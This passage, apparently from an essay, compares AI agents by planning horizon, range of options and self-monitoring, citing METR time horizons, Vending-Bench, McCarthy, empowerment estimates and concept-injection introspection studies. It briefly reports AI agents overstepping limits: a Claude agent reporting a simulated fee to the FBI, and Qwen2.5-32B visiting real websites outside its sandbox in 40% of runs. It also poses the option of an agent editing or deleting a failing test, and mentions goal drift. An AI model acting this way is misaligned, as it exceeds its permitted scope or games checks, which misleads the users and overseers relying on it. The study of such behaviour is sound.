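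Repeated runs are also evidence against the idea that agents fail by slipping at random on one of many steps. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, and success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would all succeed or all fail. The actual figure is 83%. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. So agents often fail because a particular task demands something they cannot do. The missing ability might be foresight or, equally, knowledge of an obscure file format, and pass/fail results do not distinguish the two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical problems, likewise treats such horizons as summaries of how success varies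 with difficulty, not as measurements of a mechanism.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in task time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes can often replace foresight. For example, an agent translating a program into another language can run the compiler, fix the first error and repeat. It could fix five hundred errors this way without planning beyond the next one.

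METR excludes work that people could trivially divide up, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers a new problem. The agent must remember what it has already tried, but it can deal with each problem as it arises. The agent needs foresight when an early choice has later consequences that it cannot undo.

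### Looking ahead inside the model

Researchers have found more direct evidence of planning by examining the computation inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". As TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* explains, the researchers found that at the break between the lines, Claude was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it". A system that produces one token at a time could instead improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

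When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit" at the line break, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and did not rhyme. These interventions show that the model represents a later word and that this representation guides the words before it, as a planning horizon requires.

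The horizon in this case is only one line of verse. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gives an example with an even shorter horizon. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". It has to anticipate "astronomer" to choose "An" over "A".

Newer models can do far more reasoning without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without chain of thought, the written reasoning that models usually produce before they answer. It estimates that Astra's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. These figures again measure human working time, so Astra is not necessarily looking half an hour ahead. The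 result makes written plans a less complete record of how far ahead a model looks.

LLM agents can nevertheless do much of their long-range planning in text. An agent writes a list of steps, and the harness includes the list in later prompts. The plan may cover months, but it counts toward the agent's planning horizon only if it affects what the agent does. Researchers could check this by deleting or altering a late step and seeing whether the agent's earlier actions change, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit".

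### Running a simulated business

A business simulation tests foresight better than debugging does, because the agent can't recover money it spends on the wrong stock. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods that arrive days later, and set prices.

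Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. Its worst run ended below the $500 it had started with. Typical failures were forgetting orders and misjudging delivery times. In one run, Claude tried to stock goods that had not arrived, decided that the business had failed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a simple lack of memory does not explain them. Scores have since risen, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year in the successor test, Vending-Bench 2, with about $8,000.

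A high score does not prove that an agent plans far ahead. A shopkeeper who reorders crisps whenever fewer than ten packets remain may do well for years without thinking beyond the next delivery. Choosing the right threshold takes foresight, but the shopkeeper can follow it without any. A better test would be to tell the agent that a supplier will close in three months, then check whether it starts looking for another one before the deliveries stop.

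### Keeping a plan

Foresight is of little use to an agent that abandons each plan before carrying it out. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention, unlike a desire, is a kind of commitment. Someone may want both to visit her sister on Saturday and to paint the kitchen. Once she intends to visit her sister, she stops comparing the two and turns down invitations that would clash with the visit. Her plan is incomplete at first, and she fills in details such as train times later. She would reconsider if her sister fell ill, but not every time she walks past the kitchen.

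Bratman thinks people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate, and because other people and their own later selves need to rely on what they will do. Some machines need them less. A chess program can discard its planned line and search again before every move, since the position on the board contains the information needed to choose a move.

Keeping a plan matters more when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation, when an agent's judgments vary over time, or when half-finished work is useless. LLM agents often face all three conditions. Suppose an agent could speed up a slow program by rewriting its storage code or by adding a cache, each of which would take five hours. If chance differences in the tokens it generates make it start over on the other approach every two hours, it will finish neither, even though each plan covered the full five hours.

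An LLM agent's ability to keep a plan also depends on its harness. If the harness condenses the history and drops the reason for an earlier decision, the agent may reverse that decision without realising there was a reason for it. Anthropic has agents leave files for the next session, which helps a plan survive, but the agent may still not follow it, since long runs can also lead to goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned aim.

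A comparison of planning horizons should therefore record both how far an agent looks ahead when it chooses and how long its plans last, because either can be long when the other is short. A chess program may look thirty moves ahead and keep none of its plan. A script that backs up files every night can follow the same schedule for ten years without predicting anything.

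## Range of options: what a system can do, represents and compares

The second measure, range of options, is how many courses of action an agent has and how many of them it considers. An agent could plan a year ahead along one path without ever noticing that there were others.

Long before LLM agents existed, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, held in *Free Will: Even for Robots* (2000) that free will is "not an all-or-nothing thing" and that some agents have more of it than others, or a different kind. *Introduction to the special issue on philosophical foundations of artificial intelligence* (Akman, 2000) summarizes this view by calling free will "a graded capability". McCarthy was a compatibilist who wanted to know what sort of free will would make robots more useful, so he left praise and blame aside. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens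 choices, not the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### What an agent can achieve

McCarthy distinguishes an external side of free will from an introspective one. The external side is everything that an agent P could bring about in a situation s:

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

Here x is usually a result, such as having a new house or giving checkmate, rather than a single movement. The set of achievable results includes bad ones, since a chess program that can win may also be able to lose by blundering. The introspective side is what the agent knows about this set. Someone can know that she has a checkmate in three because she read it in a newspaper's chess column, even if she hasn't found the moves. McCarthy thought the chess programs of his day had a large set of achievable results but very little knowledge of it as a set.

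To explain what "can" means in a deterministic world, he describes three simple machines, or automata. Each one's state is a whole number, and all three start at 0. At every step:

- Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state. It sends automaton 2 the signal 2 if its own state is 0, and the signal 1 otherwise.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 plus twice the signal from automaton 3.
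- Automaton 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0, and otherwise adds 1. It sends the signal 0 if its state is 0, and the signal 1 otherwise.

At the first step, automaton 1 sends 2 and automaton 3 sends 0, so automaton 2 moves from 0 to 0 + 2 + (2 × 0) = 2. After that its state only grows, so it will never be in state 1.

To find out whether automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, McCarthy cuts the wire that carries automaton 1's signal and lets an outside operator choose the signal instead. If the operator sends 1 at the first step, automaton 2 goes to state 1, so automaton 1 can bring about that state, but it won't. If the operator takes over automaton 3's wire instead, automaton 1 still sends 2, and automaton 2 goes to state 2 or higher, so automaton 3 can't bring about state 1. All three machines are deterministic, yet there is a definite difference between what automaton 1 won't do and what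 automaton 3 can't do.

What a machine can do, in this sense, depends on its position in the system, so a machine with different internals would have the same options in automaton 1's place. It also depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. If an operator could control a person's joints directly, some sequence of movements would carry the person over a building, so in that sense the person can jump over it. If the operator controls only the nerve signals to the muscles, the person is too weak to make the jump but can ride a unicycle without having learned. If the boundary is still further in, between the person's decisions and their knowledge, they cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because they don't know it.

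An LLM agent's options also depend on what "can" means. In the widest sense, the agent can log in to any account, because it can output any string of characters, including the account's password. In a narrower sense, it cannot log in until it finds the password. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing agents, because in the widest sense all agents that can output the same characters have the same options.

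### Comparing consequences

In McCarthy's own ranking, a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind, and a human has a lot. He grants the chess program a little because it considers alternatives, scoring each legal move and playing the one with the highest score. A human player can also compare the consequences in detail and think about the set of moves as a whole. For example, players call a position "cramped" when few of its moves avoid disaster, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy guessed that a program would need this richer way of handling choices to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, with only a millionth of the computing power.

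In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) proposes that free will requires, at minimum, that a system first work out its possible actions and their consequences, and then do whichever it prefers. In his example, greedy John can take an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million. John prefers more wealth, so he takes the first. He need not be aware that he has free will, and the procedure that picks his action can be completely deterministic.

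A system that reacts directly to its situation has no free will on this definition. McCarthy imagines animals that evolve a blink reflex and can then avoid many eye injuries. This makes the injuries "evitable" in Dennett's sense, but blinking involves no comparison. An animal does make a comparison when it decides whether to push through a thorny bush by weighing what lies beyond it against the danger to its eyes. Dennett told McCarthy by email that he did not see significant free will in the blink reflex either.

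McCarthy's test depends on how a system works inside, so two systems that behave identically can get different verdicts. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has this simple free will, but one that looks up every position in a table does not, even if it always plays the same moves. Ken Thompson built programs that play chess endings from tables covering every position of five or fewer pieces. The noughts-and-crosses case is a problem for List's argument about chess computers because both programs compute the same fixed function, but only one works out what would happen if it moved elsewhere.

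McCarthy suggests an experiment for cases where nobody can inspect the mechanism, which he designed for apes. The ape pushes a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and lands in front of either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is probably following the prize's path in its mind. One could test a language model the same way, as long as the answers are not in its training text.

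### Options available, represented and compared

McCarthy's two papers suggest distinguishing between the options an agent has, those it represents, and those it compares. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program that is failing a test.

An agent's available options are the results it can bring about through some sequence of commands. The agent can correct the calculation, change the test's expected value, delete the test, or go back to an older version of a software library. The harness limits these options. For example, if it blocks internet access and the machine has no copy of the older library version, the agent can't go back to that version.

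The represented options are the ones that appear in the agent's processing, whether in written notes or in the model's internal states. The agent may think only of correcting the calculation and of changing the expected value. In that case the older library is not a represented option, even if it would be the best solution, much like Dennett's door that nobody knows about.

The compared options are those whose consequences the agent works out and weighs against each other. If an agent mentions in its notes that it could change the expected value, but carries on with its first idea without considering what the change would lead to, it has represented two options without comparing them.

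An agent can also represent options it does not have, as when it calls a tool that doesn't exist. Imagining more options does not give it more freedom, so a long list of ideas is little evidence of freedom until somebody checks which would work.

Each of the three numbers needs its own evidence. An engineer can learn a lot about the available options from the harness's permissions. Asking the agent to list its options gives a rough idea of which ones it represents. However, the list may omit options the model considered but didn't write down, and may include options it produced only because someone asked.

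To check whether an agent compares its options, a user can change the facts and see whether its choice changes. If the agent chose to correct the calculation, the user could rerun the task and add that the tax rules changed last month, so the test's expected value is out of date. An agent that compares the two options should now change the expected value. If it still rewrites a correct calculation, the alternative probably had little influence on its first choice. A single switch could come from a simple learned rule, so the experiment needs several unfamiliar changes, much as the ape must be given new arrangements of baffles.

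### Counting options

The obvious measure of range is the number of options. Economists have asked when such a count is justified, because a person may value freedom of choice apart from whatever they end up choosing. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three axioms force anyone who ranks sets of options by freedom to count them:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
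- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If one set ranks at least as high as another, it still does after the same new option joins both, and the reverse also holds.

The proof builds up from small sets. By the first axiom, {a} ranks level with {c}. Adding b to both shows that {a, b} ranks level with {b, c}. In the same way, {b} ranks level with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ranks level with {c, d}. So {a, b} ranks level with {c, d}, and the same steps work for any other pairs and then for sets of three, four and so on. By the second axiom, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so any set of three options ranks above any set of two. The same argument applies to larger sets, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

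Near-identical options add little freedom, but the third axiom ignores whether a new option resembles those already in the set. Suppose one command displays a file, a second displays it with line numbers, and a third deletes it. A set containing only the first command ranks equal to a set containing only the third. The third axiom implies that the two sets remain equal when the second command is added to both. A choice between two ways of displaying the file would then offer as much freedom as a choice between displaying and deleting it, which is hard to believe. Ignoring similarity is a serious defect for coding agents, because an agent can write the same program in millions of ways just by renaming the variables.

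In his second paper, McCarthy compares situations without counting options. He calls one situation at least as free as another if every result achievable by a single action in the second is also achievable by a single action in the first. A second way of doing the same thing therefore adds no freedom. But most situations can't be ranked this way. For example, a chess program can give checkmate on its board and a coding agent can delete a file. If neither can do what the other can, neither ranks above the other.

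### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which deals with duplicates and still gives a number. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later senses. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The measure builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the agent's action, S′ what it senses afterwards and s its present state, then

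empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action, and the maximum is over all possible ways of setting those probabilities. When every action has one certain result, this comes to the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of distinct results.

Suppose a robot can move left, right, up or down. In the open, the four actions have four distinct results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corridor with walls above and below, "up" and "down" both leave the robot where it is, so there are three distinct results and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a box where no action changes what the robot senses, its empowerment is 0. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. If an agent has two actions, and each has the intended result 90% of the time and the other action's result 10% of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared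 with 1 bit if both actions were reliable.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why empowerment is defined as a maximum. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same result and the last leads to a different one. If the agent picks among them evenly, it nearly always gets the common result, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can bring about two results, and the calculation accounts for both by giving the odd action half the probability, which yields 1 bit. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

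Empowerment also depends on the number of steps allowed. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it for sequences of K actions and the state they end in. With two moves on an open grid, the robot has 16 possible sequences, but they end on only 9 different squares, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Comparing two agents' empowerment requires using the same number of steps for both, and it is unclear what would count as the same number for a chess program and a coding agent.

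Empowerment also has a problem with similar options. It counts two results as different whenever the agent's sensors can distinguish them, so an agent that senses every character in a file gains empowerment from being able to rename variables. The measure also doesn't account for how much a result matters. It covers only the available options, so a robot that picks its moves by rolling dice has the same empowerment as one that plans, if both are on the same square and have the same motors and sensors.

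### Estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment is easy to calculate for a robot on a grid but very hard for an agent that reads and writes text, because the same situation can be worded in countless ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) trains two neural networks on records of an agent's runs. Both learn to pick out what actually happened later from a set of decoys, but only one is given the action the agent took. The size of that network's advantage indicates how much the action affected the future.

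Effective empowerment differs from the original measure because it leaves out the maximum and uses the actions that the agent tends to take, which makes it partly a measure of behaviour. By its formula, an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero, even if it had compared fifty options each time. The experiments avoid this by giving the agent different goals in different runs, so a capable agent has reason to act differently from the same starting point.

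Song and colleagues first tested their estimates on two games for which they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent moves around a small grid with boxes in the way, and in the other it solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between three rods. The estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The agent's score was very low when boxes confined it to two squares. The score was higher when the agent had an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes.

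The researchers then removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents had the same moves available as before but used them less effectively. Agents also fell further below the theoretical maximum when they were given more boxes or disks.

In more realistic settings, effective empowerment is less closely linked to ability. The team tested four models on WebArena, a set of copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Higher effective empowerment correlated with better performance on three of the four kinds of site, at 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high effective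 empowerment on the copy of Reddit but did its tasks badly, because in 40% of its runs it used its options to visit outside websites, including the real Reddit.

A test with simulated customer service exposed a worse flaw. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, with the largest model highest, as expected. On retail tasks, where none of the models succeeded more than 7% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models kept calling tools that did not exist or using them wrongly. Each mistake returned a different error message, and the estimate counted this variety as influence.

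The measure worked better for single moments. The researchers altered one website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and never without that memory. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative even though true mutual information cannot. As in McCarthy's example of the secret telephone number, the agent gained a large set of options when it found out what to type, although the keyboard stayed the same.

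These are old models, and Song and colleagues concede that more options do not always mean more power. Their example is a salary negotiation, where one good job offer helps more than several poor ones.

### How alike model outputs are

An easier way to look for represented options is to ask a model the same open question many times and see how much its answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page. It reports in detail on 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the researchers used these lists to score how similar two answers were, with a score close to 1 for pairs that mean nearly the same thing.

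When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If this is typical, a harness that consults several models for ideas gets fewer distinct options than one would expect from the number of models.

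Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, though they call this a reference for the scale and not a proper baseline. To find a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. Such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. So part of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style, but not all of it, since the pairs that Jiang's team measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

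The critics also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The critics found 37 different comparisons in total, but 26 of them appeared only in the 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Answers that gave a single metaphor nearly always used one of a handful.

The menus show that a model can produce alternatives that its single answers would hardly ever reveal. Fifty river metaphors are therefore weak evidence that a model can think of nothing else, and they don't show that it failed to compare options. A chess master who weighs six moves and plays the best one will play it again in the same position, so her play will look less varied than that of a beginner who moves at random. In the customer-service tests, Song and colleagues found that the variety of states an agent visited correlated at −0.71 with its performance,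 because the better models made fewer different tool calls.

Rewording the request changes the mix of answers more clearly than the number of ideas. One version told the models to consider what metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that Schaeffer's team could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, though this increase could be chance. Still, an instruction to avoid the usual metaphor could do something that chance variation can't, because a model that follows it has to represent the obvious answer and reject it for a reason.

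### Sampling temperature

Engineers can also vary a model's output with a setting called the temperature. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T).

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only three words can follow: "river" with a score of 5, "thief" with 3 and "weaver" with 2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. Near 0, the model writes "river" every time. The scores are the same each time. A higher temperature makes the lower-ranked words come up more often, but it doesn't add new options or make the model evaluate further where each one would lead.

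A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, perhaps a hundred thousand options, but scoring options need not involve comparing their consequences. McCarthy's table-driven program could store a score for every move without working out what any of them leads to. Some scores do reflect looking ahead, as when Claude wrote a line of verse to end in "rabbit". The model does this while computing the scores, before the temperature has any effect.

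Temperature has limits even as a source of variety. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2.0 and used min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the leading one, to keep the text coherent. They report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure to do so here is weak evidence about other methods.

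Temperature can still affect an agent's options indirectly. Each token a model samples becomes part of its input, so drawing "thief" by chance may start a line of thought that the model would not otherwise have followed. The agent might plan to correct the payroll calculation in one run and to restore the old library in another. But it may still consider only one plan in each run. McCarthy also agreed with those who say that randomness makes no difference to free will.

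The result is different if the harness collects the plans and something evaluates them. A coding agent's harness might sample ten solutions from the model at a high temperature, run the tests on each and keep the one that passes the most. The model may not have compared options within any single sample, but the agent as a whole has compared ten, or fewer if some of them differ only in variable names.

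## Self-monitoring: whether a system tracks and corrects itself

The third measure is self-monitoring, which means that a system tracks its own states, errors and progress and changes what it does next as a result. A coding agent may compare ten solutions and still fail to notice that all ten rest on the same misunderstanding of the task.

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room but not itself. If its sensor reads three degrees too low, it will keep overheating the room because it has nothing to check the sensor against. A backup program may log its errors but never read the log. It keeps a record of itself, but deleting that record would not change how it behaves. A coding agent does monitor itself if it notices that its plan for speeding up a program has failed and replaces the plan.

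Researchers could test whether an agent uses its record of itself by falsifying the record. For example, they could change the agent's notes so that a successful plan appears to have failed. If the agent then checks the result again or tries something else, the notes affect what it does.

A robot that slows down when it senses its wheels slipping is monitoring itself, even if it never says anything about itself. A language model can write "let me double-check" and then repeat its first answer without checking anything, so such statements aren't enough to show self-monitoring. The definition of self-monitoring doesn't mention consciousness, so a system can meet it whether or not it experiences anything.

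### Alarms and managers

Engineers have a practical reason to build self-monitoring into machines. A single controller that handles every possible circumstance is complicated and hard to change. It is often simpler to add a mechanism that monitors a basic controller and modifies it based on how it performs (Sloman, 2008). *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* describes several kinds of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

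An alarm monitors constantly and can interrupt everything else in an emergency. It relies on fast pattern recognition, so it misses some emergencies and reacts to false ones. "Meta-management" covers both monitoring and control, which includes deciding when an alarm may interrupt and replacing a method that doesn't suit the situation. For example, a harness that halts an LLM agent after it issues the same command five times contains an alarm. An agent that works out why it kept repeating the command and then changes its approach is using meta-management.

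Sloman also distinguishes trivial from non-trivial introspection. A program that checks the contents of one of its registers (small storage cells in the processor) introspects trivially. Non-trivial introspection requires a subsystem that runs alongside the others and describes high-level states, such as beliefs and plans, in a lasting form that can be used for many purposes.

Self-monitoring requires the ability to represent a belief without holding it. In Sloman's example, one person can describe another's belief that there are fairies in his garden without believing in fairies. An agent needs this ability to think about its own past beliefs. If it writes "I assumed the file was sorted", it records a belief it has since given up, much as a person does by saying, in Dennett's phrase, "it seemed like a good idea at the time".

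Introspection can go wrong like any other kind of perception, so an agent's description of itself needs checking against evidence about what is going on inside it. Some philosophers have claimed that nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them. Sloman compares this to saying that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports, which is true but trivial, because the reported voltage may still differ from the actual one.

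### Farnsworth's conditions

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) argues that a system needs an internal model of itself to have free will. He uses "robot" for living things as well as machines. The system must use this model to generate its options, and evaluate them by a goal that it also generates internally. It must also have a definite self, more than one option that it might carry out, and an internal way of choosing that isn't random.

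His hypothetical "free-will machine" works in a cycle:

1. It represents its own present state and its surroundings, and identifies the responses it could make.
2. It calculates what future state each response would lead to.
3. It picks the future that best satisfies its goal.
4. It carries out the matching response, which puts it in a new state, and the cycle starts again.

McCarthy's chess program works out the consequences of its moves, but its model contains only the board. A delivery robot needs a model of itself to predict that a longer route would drain its battery before it got home.

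Farnsworth's "deep free-will" requires at least two nested levels of goal and choice. Someone who wants to drink a bottle of whisky in one sitting is superficially free if nothing stops him, and deeply free if he can also consider the consequences and control the desire. Farnsworth calls the number of levels "will-nestedness". A bacterium that swims towards glucose scores one, because it cannot choose either of the two internal settings that govern its search, a threshold concentration of glucose and the time it spends tumbling at random. If it could adjust them according to a plan of its own, it would score two. Farnsworth thinks most or all vertebrates probably score at least two.

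Farnsworth argues that no agent chooses its highest goal, because choosing it for a reason would take a still higher goal. The series has to end with a goal that evolution, a designer or chance supplied. This applies to humans too, so he concludes that no agent is ultimately free, though one can be more deeply free than another.

Farnsworth considers the computing easy enough for machines. He thinks present robots fail because they are not "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts each depend on the whole for their existence. His standard example is a bacterial cell. In the chemical version of the idea, molecules in the system catalyse all of its reactions, and those reactions make all of its molecules from outside raw materials. A Mars rover can operate far from any human, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of its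 makers, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover and its human design team together seem to qualify as a Kantian whole.

The requirement is meant to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argues that a free agent would have to cause itself and that this is impossible. A cell that builds itself has at least some part in making itself what it is. But Farnsworth admits in passing that material self-construction may not be essential to self-determination.

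His admission is well founded. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that their body didn't make and can't replace, yet nobody thinks the surgeon removed some of their free will. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule. If the copy fails the test because of its origin, two cells that work the same way differ in freedom. If it passes because it maintains itself once assembled, a designed robot that could repair itself and make its own spare parts should pass too.

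Farnsworth also treats an organism's highest goal as internal even though evolution supplied it. An engineer's goal for a robot can be just as firmly built in. Unlike evolution, the engineer may still be able to change the goal, but that depends on who controls the robot now, not on who built it. The requirement that a system construct itself would exclude even a robot that nobody could control any longer. List describes Farnsworth's conditions as more demanding than his own, which place no requirement on how a system came to exist.

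Farnsworth's other conditions are still useful for comparing machines without the requirement that a system be a Kantian whole. Machines can be compared by whether their predictions include themselves and whether they can revise their goals.

### Injecting concepts into a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a language model's inner states and checked whether its descriptions of them changed too, to test whether those descriptions have any basis. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

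Lindsey counts a model's report on its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. It must also have registered the state before describing it, and not just output a word that was already active. He has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

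Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a change to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted their average for other words to get a list of numbers that represents bread. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the numbers for one of 50 words, and asked whether it detected anything.

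At the best injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network), Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word. Without an injection, the publicly released models reported none in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

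The model still usually failed. In one trial where Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. It also did far worse without a warning that a thought might be injected. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave replies suggestive of introspection in 2 of 50 trials. An agent at work has to notice its errors without being warned that it may have made one.

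Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-monitoring in ordinary work. He put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. The model apparently uses its earlier activations as well as the text to judge whether an output was its own. An agent with this ability might notice when it has written something it didn't intend.

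### Replications and criticisms

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

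The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones could take more than 40. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept far less at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual, which in Sloman's terms is an alarm, but can't identify it and then guess.

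Qwen's reports of injection are not fully reliable, because it also agreed with absurd claims while under injection. At one of the settings where the effect was clearest, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real question about injection, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the result. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) reports a similar complication. Injection hardly changed the answers to questions with an obvious answer, but it raised the chance of a "yes" to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8%, compared with up to 39.1% for questions about injection.

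Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change injected into their activations from an odd prompt. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The models may therefore be reacting to anything irregular.

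Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in their strong sense, in which a system represents its own representations. A one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold.

Such a rule would count as self-monitoring, as defined here, if its output changed what the system did next. But a monitor that confuses internal faults with odd inputs is of limited use, because the two call for different corrections. An agent that has read a misleading document should distrust the document, while an agent whose own reasoning has gone wrong should go back to an earlier step.

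*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traces this detection to a definite mechanism in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The model answers "no" by default, and some internal features suppress that answer when they respond to an injected concept. Before the later training that turns it into an assistant, the model lacked this circuit and reported detecting something in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

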